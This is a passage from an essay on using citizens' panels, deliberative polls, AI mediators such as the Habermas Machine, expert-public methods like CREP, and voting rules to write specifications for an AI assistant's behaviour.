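|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |
| 200 | 2% | 37% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 8% |

Larger groups are almost certain to have someone on the panel, but the number of seats they get still varies. If 15% of the population is disabled, a simple lottery for 100 seats will pick ten or fewer disabled people about one time in ten. Chance can also change the result of a close vote. Suppose that 52% of the population would support a rule if they all went through the same deliberation. A random panel of 100 would have about a 31% chance of voting against it by a majority. With 1,000 members, the chance would be about 10%. A random panel of 100 is very unlikely to vote 70 to 30 for a position that most of the population would reject after the same deliberation.

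### What stratification corrects

Most conveners reduce these accidents by *stratifying* the second stage of the lottery, which means filling a set number of seats from each age group, region and so on. This can guarantee two seats to a group that makes up 2% of the population, as long as the convener thought of the group beforehand and people from it agreed to come. The convener can also reserve more than two seats for the group so that its members can disagree with each other, but this lowers everyone else's chance of selection.

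A panel of 100 can match the population on only a few traits at once. Four age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and twelve regions make 384 combinations, far more than the 100 seats. Organisers therefore usually match each trait separately, so a panel with the right number of women and of young people may still have hardly any young women.

Self-selection is harder to correct. Suppose that half the population thinks the assistant should help the son and half disagrees. The convener invites 10,000 people. Supporters are more interested in the technology, so 6% of them accept, compared with 3% of opponents. That gives 300 supporters and 150 opponents. If the same pattern holds at every age and in every region, a panel that matches the population on age and region will still be about two-thirds supporters.

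The convener can ask about assisted dying on the reply form and stratify by the answers. This corrects the imbalance on that question, but volunteers may also differ from people who decline in ways the form doesn't cover, such as how much they trust technology companies. Payment, childcare and translation bring in some people who would otherwise refuse, but the convener still won't know what people who refused every invitation would have thought.

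### From briefing to recommendation

Members usually begin with a briefing on the basic facts and the main arguments. They then question experts, discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator, and make a recommendation. The convener can influence the result at each stage, often without meaning to.

Calling the practice "suicide tourism" in the briefing would give members a different first impression from calling it "choosing a peaceful death abroad". If the briefing describes only full help and complete refusal, members may never consider an assistant that answers legal questions but does not arrange travel. Inviting people who disagree about the issue to review the text should catch the most obvious slant, though they may all assume the same set of options.

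When members question experts, what they learn depends on who is there to answer. A palliative doctor may tell them that good care can control most pain, but they also need to hear from someone who knows how many patients receive that care. There is rarely time for every question, so someone also has to choose which to ask.

A facilitator keeps the discussion moving and tries to stop confident speakers from dominating it, but she also has to decide what is relevant. If a member asks why a company should be making rules about assisted dying at all, she may bring the group back to the agenda, even though the member's objection to that agenda is reasonable.

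A citizens' assembly usually ends by writing its own recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, members instead fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussion. This makes it easy to measure how their opinions changed, but they can only judge proposals that somebody else has written. Organisers can introduce all these distortions by accident, and someone could also introduce them deliberately. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) similarly warns that people could manipulate a society's values to influence AI systems that follow them.

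### Meta's Community Forums

Meta, which owns Facebook, has held several large deliberative polls on AI. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. Meta had already used it with his Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2022 for a forum on bullying in virtual reality. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 forum, which asked what principles should guide how AI chatbots deal with users.

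The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, countries that Meta had chosen. About a third, 5,476 people, said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which answered the surveys but did not deliberate. In the end 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 people in the control group completed the second survey.

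Over one weekend, the participants considered 38 proposals, each with background material and arguments on both sides. An advisory committee had checked the material and supplied many of the experts. An online platform ran the small video discussions. It managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members, intervened when people were rude and moved each group through the agenda. Near the end, it helped each group agree on questions for the experts. Using software avoids the bias of a human facilitator, but the groups still had to follow an agenda that others had written.

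The table gives the percentage of participants who supported four of the proposals before and after deliberating.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Draw on the user's national organisations whatever their human rights record | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 35 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
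| Draw on them unless their views conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68 | 51 → 62 |

In all four countries, a majority ended up wanting chatbots to respect national perspectives within limits set by human rights. These participants would probably want even a fair procedure to have substantive limits, at least for chatbots.

The first two proposals were not worded neutrally. Both said a chatbot would use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", which told participants there was a benefit before they had judged that for themselves. But support for secretly using the conversations still fell everywhere, so this framing did not decide the result.

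People can also change their minds because of something in the news, or because answering a survey made them think. Chang and colleagues therefore compared the average change among participants with the change in the control group:

$$D = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $P$ is the participants' average rating of a proposal and $C$ is the control group's. Most proposals were rated on a scale up to 10. In Brazil, the participants' rating of the secret use of past conversations fell by 1.06, while the control group's rose by about 0.09, so $D$ was about -1.15. This was the largest difference for any proposal in any country.

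The comparison covered 36 items in each of four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. About seven would be expected by chance if deliberation had no effect, so it probably changed some opinions. Spain had 11 significant differences, while the United States had only four. Chang and colleagues also regard unchanged opinions as results, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them.

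One German result shows why the control group is necessary. The proposal was that people could use a chatbot in their relationships without telling the other person. Participants' support hardly changed, but support in the control group fell by 0.57 points, so deliberation appeared to raise support by 0.45. The forum may have protected participants from whatever changed the controls' minds, or the two groups may have differed from the start. The second explanation is plausible because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey.

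Chang and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the participants highly representative and saying that their weighted results apply to each country's general population. YouGov weighted the results mainly by age, gender and education, but its panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The participants then volunteered again for a weekend about chatbots, and fewer than one in ten of those first surveyed attended. In each country about 60% had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release. The controls had also said they were interested, so comparing the two groups shows only how deliberation affects willing people.

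After the forum, more participants in every country thought AI has a positive impact. The share rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. Perhaps people worry less as they learn more, or perhaps the company that organised the forum, which sells AI, presented it favourably. Separating these explanations would require running the same forum with briefing materials from a critic of the industry.

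Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, announced that Meta was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Meta held another forum in October 2024, this time on *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The forum's two questions were how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

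In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part, and that academics and non-profit organisations reviewed the briefing materials. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms to agents that make assumptions.

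The announcement gives no figures from before and after the discussions, so it doesn't show which of these views came from deliberating. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, one of the guiding questions was where users see the most value in agents. Participants could say they saw little value in them, but the question was framed around benefits.

Deliberative polls can also deal with public rules. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A simple lottery for 52 seats would have about a 35% chance of selecting no one from a group that makes up 2% of the state. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists other recent public exercises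 on AI, including a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah. Rose, who used to work on Meta's forums, hopes that such exercises will let the public set priorities while experts work out the technical details.

### An AI mediator

Deliberation is expensive partly because small groups need skilled people to run them and to write down what they agree on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that people have speculated a lot about using language models for this work but done relatively little testing. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran one of the early tests at Google DeepMind and reported it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher.

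The system works with a group of about five people, who do not talk to each other:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system selects drafts by simulating an election with those rankings.
3. The members rank the selected drafts, and the system returns the winner to them.
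4. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winning statement.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank these as well.
6. The members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through an online platform.

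To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each group to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

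The machine's advantage over amateur mediators is modest, and the amateurs had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism. The result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional. Tessler and colleagues attach more importance to its speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

They measured agreement as the difference between the percentage of a group on each side of the question. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average, as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five groups. In the first set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

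In another experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and agreement did not increase, so reading other people's views is not enough to explain the effect. But agreement also seemed to rise when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that a good joint statement helps whether a person or a machine writes it.

To test whether the machine produced agreement by ignoring minorities, the researchers estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. People still moved towards the majority in more discussions (29 to 32%) than they moved towards the minority (20 to 26%).

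Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation had selected to resemble the British population. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions, and agreement rose again. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, though opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it left out the briefing and the experts. The machine does not check facts either, so a group that is wrong about a foreign law could agree on a statement that repeats the mistake.

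Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the design overvalues agreement. The system was trained to write statements that people would endorse, and it has to produce one even if the group's positions are irreconcilable. He thinks this misreads Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement when they argue but did not think they had to reach it. A statement about assisted dying that everyone can endorse might also be too vague to guide an AI assistant.

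Tessler and colleagues had themselves asked whether agreement is a good aim. They wrote that a statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they don't fully share its view. Their results partly support this, since most groups were still not unanimous after using the machine. But people also endorse statements because they are bland, and a high rating could reflect either reason.

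Palomo Hernández also objects that participants write and vote alone, so they never have to answer each other, and the machine connects their arguments for them. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly says that AI should support the human and relational parts of deliberation. Writing alone does have advantages, because nobody can interrupt and fluent speakers have less influence. But the experiments did not compare the machine with a real conversation. The people who read each other's opinions could not ask questions or reply, so an hour of ordinary discussion with a good facilitator might have done as much as the machine, or more.

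Palomo Hernández also objects that participants had no say in the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He accepts that the system doesn't have to work this way, because a group could choose its own questions and then use the machine to discuss them. A member of the panel on assisted dying could then propose asking why a company is making this rule at all, a question the facilitator might have dismissed.

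## Combining expert and public judgement

Suppose the 100 adults vote that the assistant should help the son plan his mother's journey, and the doctors and ethicists who advised them think the vote was a mistake. The developer could follow the panel because it was asked to decide, or the experts because they know more about the subject. Proposals for combining expert and public judgement usually give each group a different job, but they still need a rule for when the two disagree.

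The bioethicists Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, ask how governments should use surveys of what people want from a new technology, with self-driving cars as their example. They think a government should neither adopt the most popular preferences nor ignore them. Some people would probably rather save a member of their own ethnic group, and that would be a bad rule for cars however many people supported it. But moral philosophers disagree with each other and also rely on intuitions about particular cases, and experiments suggest that framing affects those intuitions too. Excluding everyone else's intuitions would therefore risk what Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual few".

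### From survey answers to a policy

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (CREP) adapts *reflective equilibrium*, a method of moral reasoning that Rawls described. A person using this method compares her considered judgements about particular cases with general principles, and revises one or the other until they fit together. For example, she might believe that doctors should do whatever makes patients happiest, and that a doctor may not lie to a dying man who asks how long he has. If a lie would make him happier, she has to qualify the principle or change her mind about the lie.

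CREP has four stages:

1. Researchers collect the public's judgements through surveys, focus groups or citizens' juries, which are small mini-publics. They also collect statements from expert bodies.
2. They screen these judgements and discard any that seem to come from bias, misunderstanding or the wording of a question.
3. Policymakers test the remaining judgements against competing ethical theories, common principles and professional guidelines. They work with ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public.
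4. They recommend a policy, which then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

When screening public judgements, researchers should first check that the answers are stable. If people support a rule described as saving 200 of 600 lives but oppose the same rule described as letting 400 die, their answers are poor evidence of what they value. Researchers should also check that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample resembles the population.

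They should then compare people's stated views with their behaviour. Savulescu and colleagues cite survey data in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. They conclude that such answers are a limited basis for policy. But the two groups may differ, because women who receive a prenatal diagnosis have usually chosen to be tested, and women who would continue the pregnancy anyway have less reason to take the test.

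CREP differs most from Rawls's method in its testing stage. In Rawls's method, a person starts from her own judgements and repeatedly revises her principles, hoping to reach a single justified set. Policymakers using CREP have to work with the public's judgements. They leave the theories unchanged and treat a preference as better justified the more theories support it.

Savulescu and colleagues give two reasons for counting this way. The first is that a government can justify a policy to more people if utilitarians and their opponents both have grounds to accept it. The second, more controversial reason is that agreement among theories helps to justify a policy when nobody knows which theory is right. They would dismiss any preference that most reasonable theories reject, even a very popular one.

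### The Moral Machine survey

The judgements that Savulescu and colleagues use come mostly from the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Participants saw a self-driving car that was about to kill someone whatever it did, and chose whom it should spare. Their choices produced over 40 million data points. Awad and colleagues found nine preferences, from strongest to weakest:

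1. Sparing humans over animals
2. Sparing more lives over fewer
3. Sparing the young over the old
4. Sparing people who obey the law over people who break it
5. Sparing people of high social status over those of low status
6. Sparing people of a healthy weight over overweight people
7. Sparing women over men
8. Sparing pedestrians over passengers
9. Letting the car continue on its course over making it swerve

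Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for a universal machine ethics, but how preferences rank varies by region. In a group of mainly Asian countries, people cared less about sparing the young than about sparing the law-abiding. In a group of mostly Central and South American countries, they cared almost as much about sparing people of high status as about sparing the young. A government that wants to follow the strongest preferences has to decide whether to use those of the whole world or only those of the country where the car will drive.

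The participants had also selected themselves, and most were educated young men. Savulescu and colleagues think the size of the survey reduces this problem. About 490,000 participants reported their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. Women were very slightly more inclined than men to spare women, and religious people were very slightly more inclined to spare humans over animals. Presenting the dilemmas as text or as pictures also made no difference.

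Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the nine preferences are probably global, which goes further than the evidence allows. Their check shows that the older women who took part answered much like the young men. But people who would never open an online game about fatal accidents might have answered differently, and adding more volunteers would not reveal their views. The survey also did not ask for participants' views on ethnicity or disability.

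### Number, age, sex and disability

Savulescu and colleagues apply CREP to the preferences about number, age and sex. They add disability, because another survey found that people preferred to save non-disabled patients. They then ask what supporters of three kinds of moral theory would say about each preference.

*Utilitarians* want a self-driving car to do whatever produces the most well-being. *Contractualists*, in Savulescu and colleagues' simplified version, want it to follow the rule that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they will be passengers or pedestrians. *Kantians* hold that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Savulescu and colleagues find this view in a German government ethics commission's report, which prohibits cars from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution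 in unavoidable accidents.

| Should the car consider it? | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Kantians | Result under CREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Yes, save more | Yes, save more | No | Keep |
| Age | Yes, favour the young | Probably, if the difference is large | No | Leave open |
| Sex | No | No | No | Reject |
| Disability | Only if it lowers well-being | Perhaps, if it is very severe | No | Leave open |

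The philosopher John Taurek's lifeboat case shows why contractualists would count numbers. A storm has left one sailor in one lifeboat and five in another, and the coastguard can reach only one boat in time. Someone behind the veil has an equal chance of being any of the six. If the policy is to save the larger group, her chance of surviving is 5/6, or about 83%. If the coastguard tosses a coin, it is

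$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{5}{6} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Neither Taurek nor the German commission would decide simply by saving the larger number. Taurek preferred to toss a coin because it gives every sailor the same chance, and Savulescu and colleagues think strict Kantian equality could require the same thing. The German commission held that a car may not change course to sacrifice people who were not involved.

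Few people agree with Taurek. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) put his case to adults on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Savulescu and colleagues report that 107 of 109 people chose to save the five and the other two would have tossed a coin. Arora and colleagues' published results give 88 of 90, also with two choosing the coin, so the share is about 98% either way. CREP keeps the preference for saving more people because the public, utilitarians and contractualists all support it.

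The preference for saving women has no such support. Utilitarians would need evidence that saving a woman reliably produces more well-being than saving a man. People behind the veil don't know their sex, so they would want women and men to have an equal chance of being saved. The Kantian commission forbids the distinction. CREP would reject this preference even if it had been the strongest of the nine.

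It is harder to decide whether age should count. Utilitarians and contractualists both have reason to save the young, who usually have more years to lose, and the public agrees with them. The preference for saving more people has the same support, so a simple count of theories would keep both preferences. Savulescu and colleagues leave age open because the size of the difference seems to matter. Arora and colleagues asked people which of two newborns should get a hospital's only intensive-care bed. Most chose the infant who would live longer, but two thirds preferred to toss a coin when one would live for 40 years and the other for 41.

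Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might similarly be programmed to favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but treat a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old equally. The survey supports this only indirectly, because Arora and colleagues studied newborns partly to set aside the question of patients' ages. Their online sample was also small, and 87% of participants were from the United States.

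Whether disability should affect who is saved depends partly on facts. Many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives, and other people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled. If blindness does not lower well-being, utilitarians have no reason to save a sighted person first. Savulescu and colleagues think that someone behind the veil of ignorance might want a coin toss between a blind and a sighted version of herself, but would strongly prefer to save a conscious version over a permanently unconscious one. They would collect better evidence about specific disabilities before deciding.

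Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, extends the result about number to hospitals that run short of ventilators. Ventilators will save about two of ten patients who each have a 20% chance of surviving with treatment, and about eight of ten who each have an 80% chance. A ventilator that one patient needs for six weeks could instead treat three patients who need it for two weeks each. Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson therefore made chance of survival and length of use compulsory first steps in a procedure for allocating ventilators. Later steps, such as a lottery or priority for the young, are optional, and a society could use CREP to choose among them. Savulescu acknowledges that they surveyed the public extensively but did not try to make its values cohere with the theories, so the procedure is not yet a full trial of the method.

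### Who picks the theories

The result in each row of the table depends on which theories have a column. Savulescu and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. A convener who cares most about legitimacy would use principles that the public already shares, while one who cares most about moral justification would use theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues favour the philosophers' theories because popular principles can be pernicious, though they want some balance. They admit in a footnote that legitimacy and justification can diverge, and that emphasising one over the other could change the policy.

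Schmidt and Brändle, who also write about self-driving cars, would start from the moral beliefs in an overlapping consensus and organise them through *public reason*, meaning arguments that citizens can accept whatever their wider moral or religious views. Under their approach, a government wouldn't have to decide which philosophers belong on the list, but it might find too few shared beliefs to settle a contested case.

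Counting theories also assumes that they are roughly independent. In the simplified contractualism above, a person behind the veil wants only the best chance of a long life, so she reasons much as a utilitarian does. Arora and colleagues repeated two of their questions, telling people to imagine that one of the infants would be their own future child, without knowing which. In one question, 93% had originally chosen the infant with the better chance of survival, and 89% did so behind the veil, a difference that was not statistically significant. If utilitarians and contractualists nearly always give the same answer, their agreement adds little to the evidence from either theory alone.

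Other contractualists might disagree with utilitarians more often. The philosopher John Harris, whom Arora and colleagues cite, thinks that people behind the veil would be cautious and prefer random allocation, so that nobody faces certain death because of a poor prognosis. If the table used his version of contractualism, contractualists would probably agree with the Kantians on age and disability.

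A convener can also keep adding theories until one gives the answer it wants. Savulescu considers a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who need the same ventilator and would each live another 20 years. In his surveys, the public strongly favoured the younger patient. Utilitarians have no reason to favour either, because the benefit is the same. Harris would treat them equally, since neither has reached the roughly 70 years he counts as a *fair innings*, or full span of life. Savulescu then suggests an argument from desert, that the younger patient has had less of a good life and so deserves more.

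This may be a good argument, but a convener who searched long enough could find a theory to support almost any popular preference. A convener who disliked the preference could stop searching after the utilitarians and Harris. Publishing the list of theories before anyone sees the survey results would make both tricks harder.

### Whether screening discards unwelcome views

Experts might also use the screening stage to remove opinions they dislike. Savulescu and colleagues reply that much of the screening needs no contested moral assumption. If someone gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same case, the inconsistency alone casts doubt on those answers. Experts also need no moral theory to reject a judgement that depends only on a person's skin colour.

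That is convincing for these cases, but disability is different. Savulescu and colleagues say that people who regard disability as a mere difference would see the preference for saving non-disabled people as prejudice, and that perhaps it should be screened out at the start. An expert who regards disability as a disadvantage would let the preference through to the testing stage, where some utilitarians might support it. So the screener's own opinion about disability could decide whether the public's preference is tested.

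The rule that actions count for more than words also leaves room for choice. In an earlier survey by the Moral Machine group, 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives in a crash. But when they rated their willingness to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100, they gave 50 to a car that protected them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. Willingness to buy is still a survey answer, but it is closer to action than approval is, so a screener could treat self-protection as the public's real preference. Savulescu and colleagues instead see the gap as a reason for governments to regulate cars, so that people can't benefit from others' sacrifices while avoiding their own. This seems right, but it relies on a judgement that self-interest is the wrong basis for the regulation.

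Assisted dying could easily produce a dispute of this kind. Savulescu and colleagues mention a claim that framing effects give reason to doubt the significance of strong public support for euthanasia. A convener opposed to the practice could cite that claim to justify ignoring a vote in favour of helping the son. It would be fairer to let supporters and opponents each write a version of the question, keep the answers that stay the same under both, and publish whatever the screeners discard, with their reasons.

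### When the theories split

Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no "ready recipe" for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. They say a policy based on such a preference may be legitimate but have only qualified moral justification. They also suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. In his later article, Savulescu describes revising either the theories or the intuitions when they conflict, and says that working out how to decide which to revise is still "work to be done".

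This is a serious gap, because theories often disagree on the questions people most want to put to a panel. Someone who thinks a person's own choices matter most will probably want the assistant to help the son, while someone who thinks life is sacred probably won't. CREP can rule out some bad reasons on each side, but it provides no way to choose between the two positions.

Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023), in *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, warn that letting public opinion decide these cases risks counting it twice. Suppose 65% of people think the assistant should help the son, and the policymakers find the theories evenly split. They favour helping because most people do. They also give more weight to the theory based on personal choice because it better reflects public opinion. Their evidence for this is the same 65%, so the majority gets extra influence.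 The policymakers could avoid this by checking how well each theory matches public opinion on other subjects.

Gustavsson and Lindblom also ask why public opinion should matter only in a tie. If the reason for consulting the public is democratic, it is odd to give the public such a small role. They object that CREP treats moral theory and public values as separate sources of justification. They would combine both in one process of reflective equilibrium, in which either can lead people to revise the other. This avoids a special rule for ties, but someone still has to decide which to revise when the two conflict.

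Under CREP, experts overrule a popular preference that most ethical theories reject, and the public has the most influence when the theories disagree. Policymakers write the recommendation in either case. Savulescu and colleagues accept that the people have the final say in a democracy, so voters could still adopt a preference that CREP had rejected, unless it violated a right that neither experts nor the public may override. If a company used CREP to write its AI assistant's principles, its own staff would have the final say unless it gave that power to the public.

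### Other ways to divide the work

The table gives five other arrangements. The expert veto, the partition by question and the split by step come from Steingrüber and Baum, who call such mixtures pluralistic.

| Arrangement | What citizens do | What experts do | Who prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and values | Rank the values at stake | Estimate the effects of each option | Experts on facts, citizens on values |
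| Expert veto | Say which reasons matter | Add missing reasons and strike out others | Experts |
| Partition by question | Decide some kinds of case | Decide the others | The group in charge of that kind of case |
| Split by step | For example, identify and weigh the reasons | For example, combine them into a verdict | Each group at its own step |
| Before and after | Set values in advance and review conduct later | Diagnose problems and respond to them | Officials during an emergency, within limits that citizens set |

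Leaving factual questions to experts and value questions to citizens works well for something like a speed limit. Engineers can estimate how many more people would die at a higher limit, and citizens can decide how much risk they will accept to save time. But experts may present a value judgement as a fact. Savulescu describes how British doctors short of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic worried that an age limit would break discrimination law, and used "frailty" instead. Frailty sounds like a medical finding, but according to Savulescu it stood for a patient's chance of survival, remaining years and quality of life, which a utilitarian would want to maximise. A panel that accepted frailty scores as facts would have accepted the utilitarian aim without discussing it.

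A veto lets experts correct a panel without writing the rule themselves. Suppose the panel says the assistant should consider how much work it is for the son to care for his mother. Ethicists might strike this out because it could make sick people feel that they ought to die. But the power of a veto depends on what happens when there is no rule. If the assistant refuses every request until the panel and the experts agree, an expert who opposes assisted dying can get her way by rejecting every reason to help.

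Partitioning questions avoids this, because only one group decides each case. Doctors could write the rules for questions about medication, and the panel could write the rules for travelling abroad to die. But the son may ask a question that involves both topics, such as whether his mother can safely stop a drug for the flight to the clinic. Somebody has to assign that question to one group, and a company that wanted a particular answer could choose the group more likely to give it.

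Steingrüber and Baum divide the work by step into identifying, weighing and combining reasons. Suppose the panel identifies three reasons in the son's case and scores their strength. His mother's freedom to travel gets 5 in favour of helping, while the risk that someone is pressing her and the conflict with the law at home each get 3 against. The assistant declines if the experts add up the scores, since the total is 5 - 3 - 3 = -1, but helps if they follow the strongest single reason.

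The experts might also notice that the law exists partly to prevent pressure, so the two objections overlap. If they count them together as 4 instead of 6, the total becomes +1 and the assistant helps. Noticing the overlap is useful, but the verdict now varies between versions even though the panel's scores stay the same. Whoever combines the reasons therefore has a good deal of power, and the panel should at least approve the method before it knows the result. Steingrüber and Baum leave open which steps suit experts and which suit the public, and call this the critical question for future research.

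A 2026 proposal for citizens' assemblies on AI gives assemblies, experts and officials different tasks before, during and after an AI failure. An assembly is good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which can be done slowly, but it is badly suited to finding out why an AI system has failed, which takes specialised knowledge and often has to be done quickly. Giving a large group the technical details might also be dangerous. So experts would diagnose the failure, and officials would respond within limits that an assembly had set beforehand. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether they had acted legitimately.

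An assembly might let a developer suspend all answers about assisted dying for up to seven days if the assistant starts giving dangerous advice. The developer could then act within an hour, without waiting for a vote. A later assembly could criticise the developer for suspending answers without good reason, but by then users who needed help could have gone up to a week without it. If experts withhold dangerous technical details from the later assembly, it has to rely on their account of why the suspension was necessary. An independent specialist with full access could check that account.

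### NICE Listens

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) already divides the work in a similar way. It produces guidance on health and care, including which treatments the health service should offer. Independent committees examine the evidence and make the recommendations. But evidence alone cannot settle which trade-offs are acceptable or what would be fair, so NICE also runs a public deliberation programme called NICE Listens.

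Each dialogue works much like a mini-public and ends with recommendations to NICE. Outside contractors run the sessions to make them more independent. The dialogues resemble the first stages of CREP, except that participants hear the arguments before they give their views, so the organisers have less need to screen out hasty answers later.

In 2026 NICE announced that the next dialogue would be about AI. Participants will discuss how they want health and social care to use it, what part it should play in NICE's own work and which principles NICE should follow. NICE also wants to learn how their views develop when they have time to reflect. It says it will use the dialogue to shape its approach early, while public views can still affect the plans.

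The dialogue is advisory, so NICE and its committees have the final say if they disagree with the participants. NICE is already evaluating AI software that helps doctors diagnose strokes, and is developing a framework for using AI to review evidence. If the participants recommended against using AI to review evidence, NICE's announcement does not commit it to stop, or to explain publicly why it continued.

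## Turning many judgements into one specification

The engineers need one text to train on, whoever has the final say. The 100 adults disagree about the son's request, as a committee of ethicists would, so somebody has to combine their opinions into a specification. The objection from *indeterminacy* is that the same people with the same opinions can produce different specifications, depending on procedural details that have little to do with those opinions. The choice of voting rule may decide which option wins. Majority votes may contradict one another, or the members may agree only on wording too general to settle anything.

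### When the winner depends on the voting rule

Suppose nine members have three options. The assistant can help the son plan the whole trip (full help), explain the foreign law without arranging anything (information only), or refuse. The members rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full help | Information only | Refusal |
| 3 | Information only | Refusal | Full help |
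| 2 | Refusal | Information only | Full help |

Under *plurality*, the option with the most first choices wins, so full help wins with four votes, even though the other five members rank it last. In head-to-head votes, the information-only option beats full help by 5 to 4 and refusal by 7 to 2. This makes it the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every rival in such votes.

One could conclude that plurality is just a bad rule, because it ignores everything below a member's first choice. That seems right here, but sometimes there is no Condorcet winner for a better rule to find. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be the same three:

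| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full help | Information only | Refusal |
| 4 | Full help | Refusal | Information only |
| 9 | Information only | Refusal | Full help |
| 4 | Refusal | Full help | Information only |
| 2 | Refusal | Information only | Full help |

The panel favours full help over information alone by 12 to 11, information alone over refusal by 13 to 10, and refusal over full help by 15 to 8. This is a *majority cycle*. Each member has a consistent ranking, but whichever option the panel adopts, a majority would prefer another.

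Three well-known rules then give three different winners:

- The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Refusal wins with 25 points, ahead of information only with 24 and full help with 20.
- *Instant runoff* eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Refusal has only six first choices, so it goes out, and full help then beats information only by 12 to 11.
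- *Ranked pairs* resolves the cycle by ignoring the head-to-head result with the smallest margin, which is the 12 to 11 for full help. Information only then comes first.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

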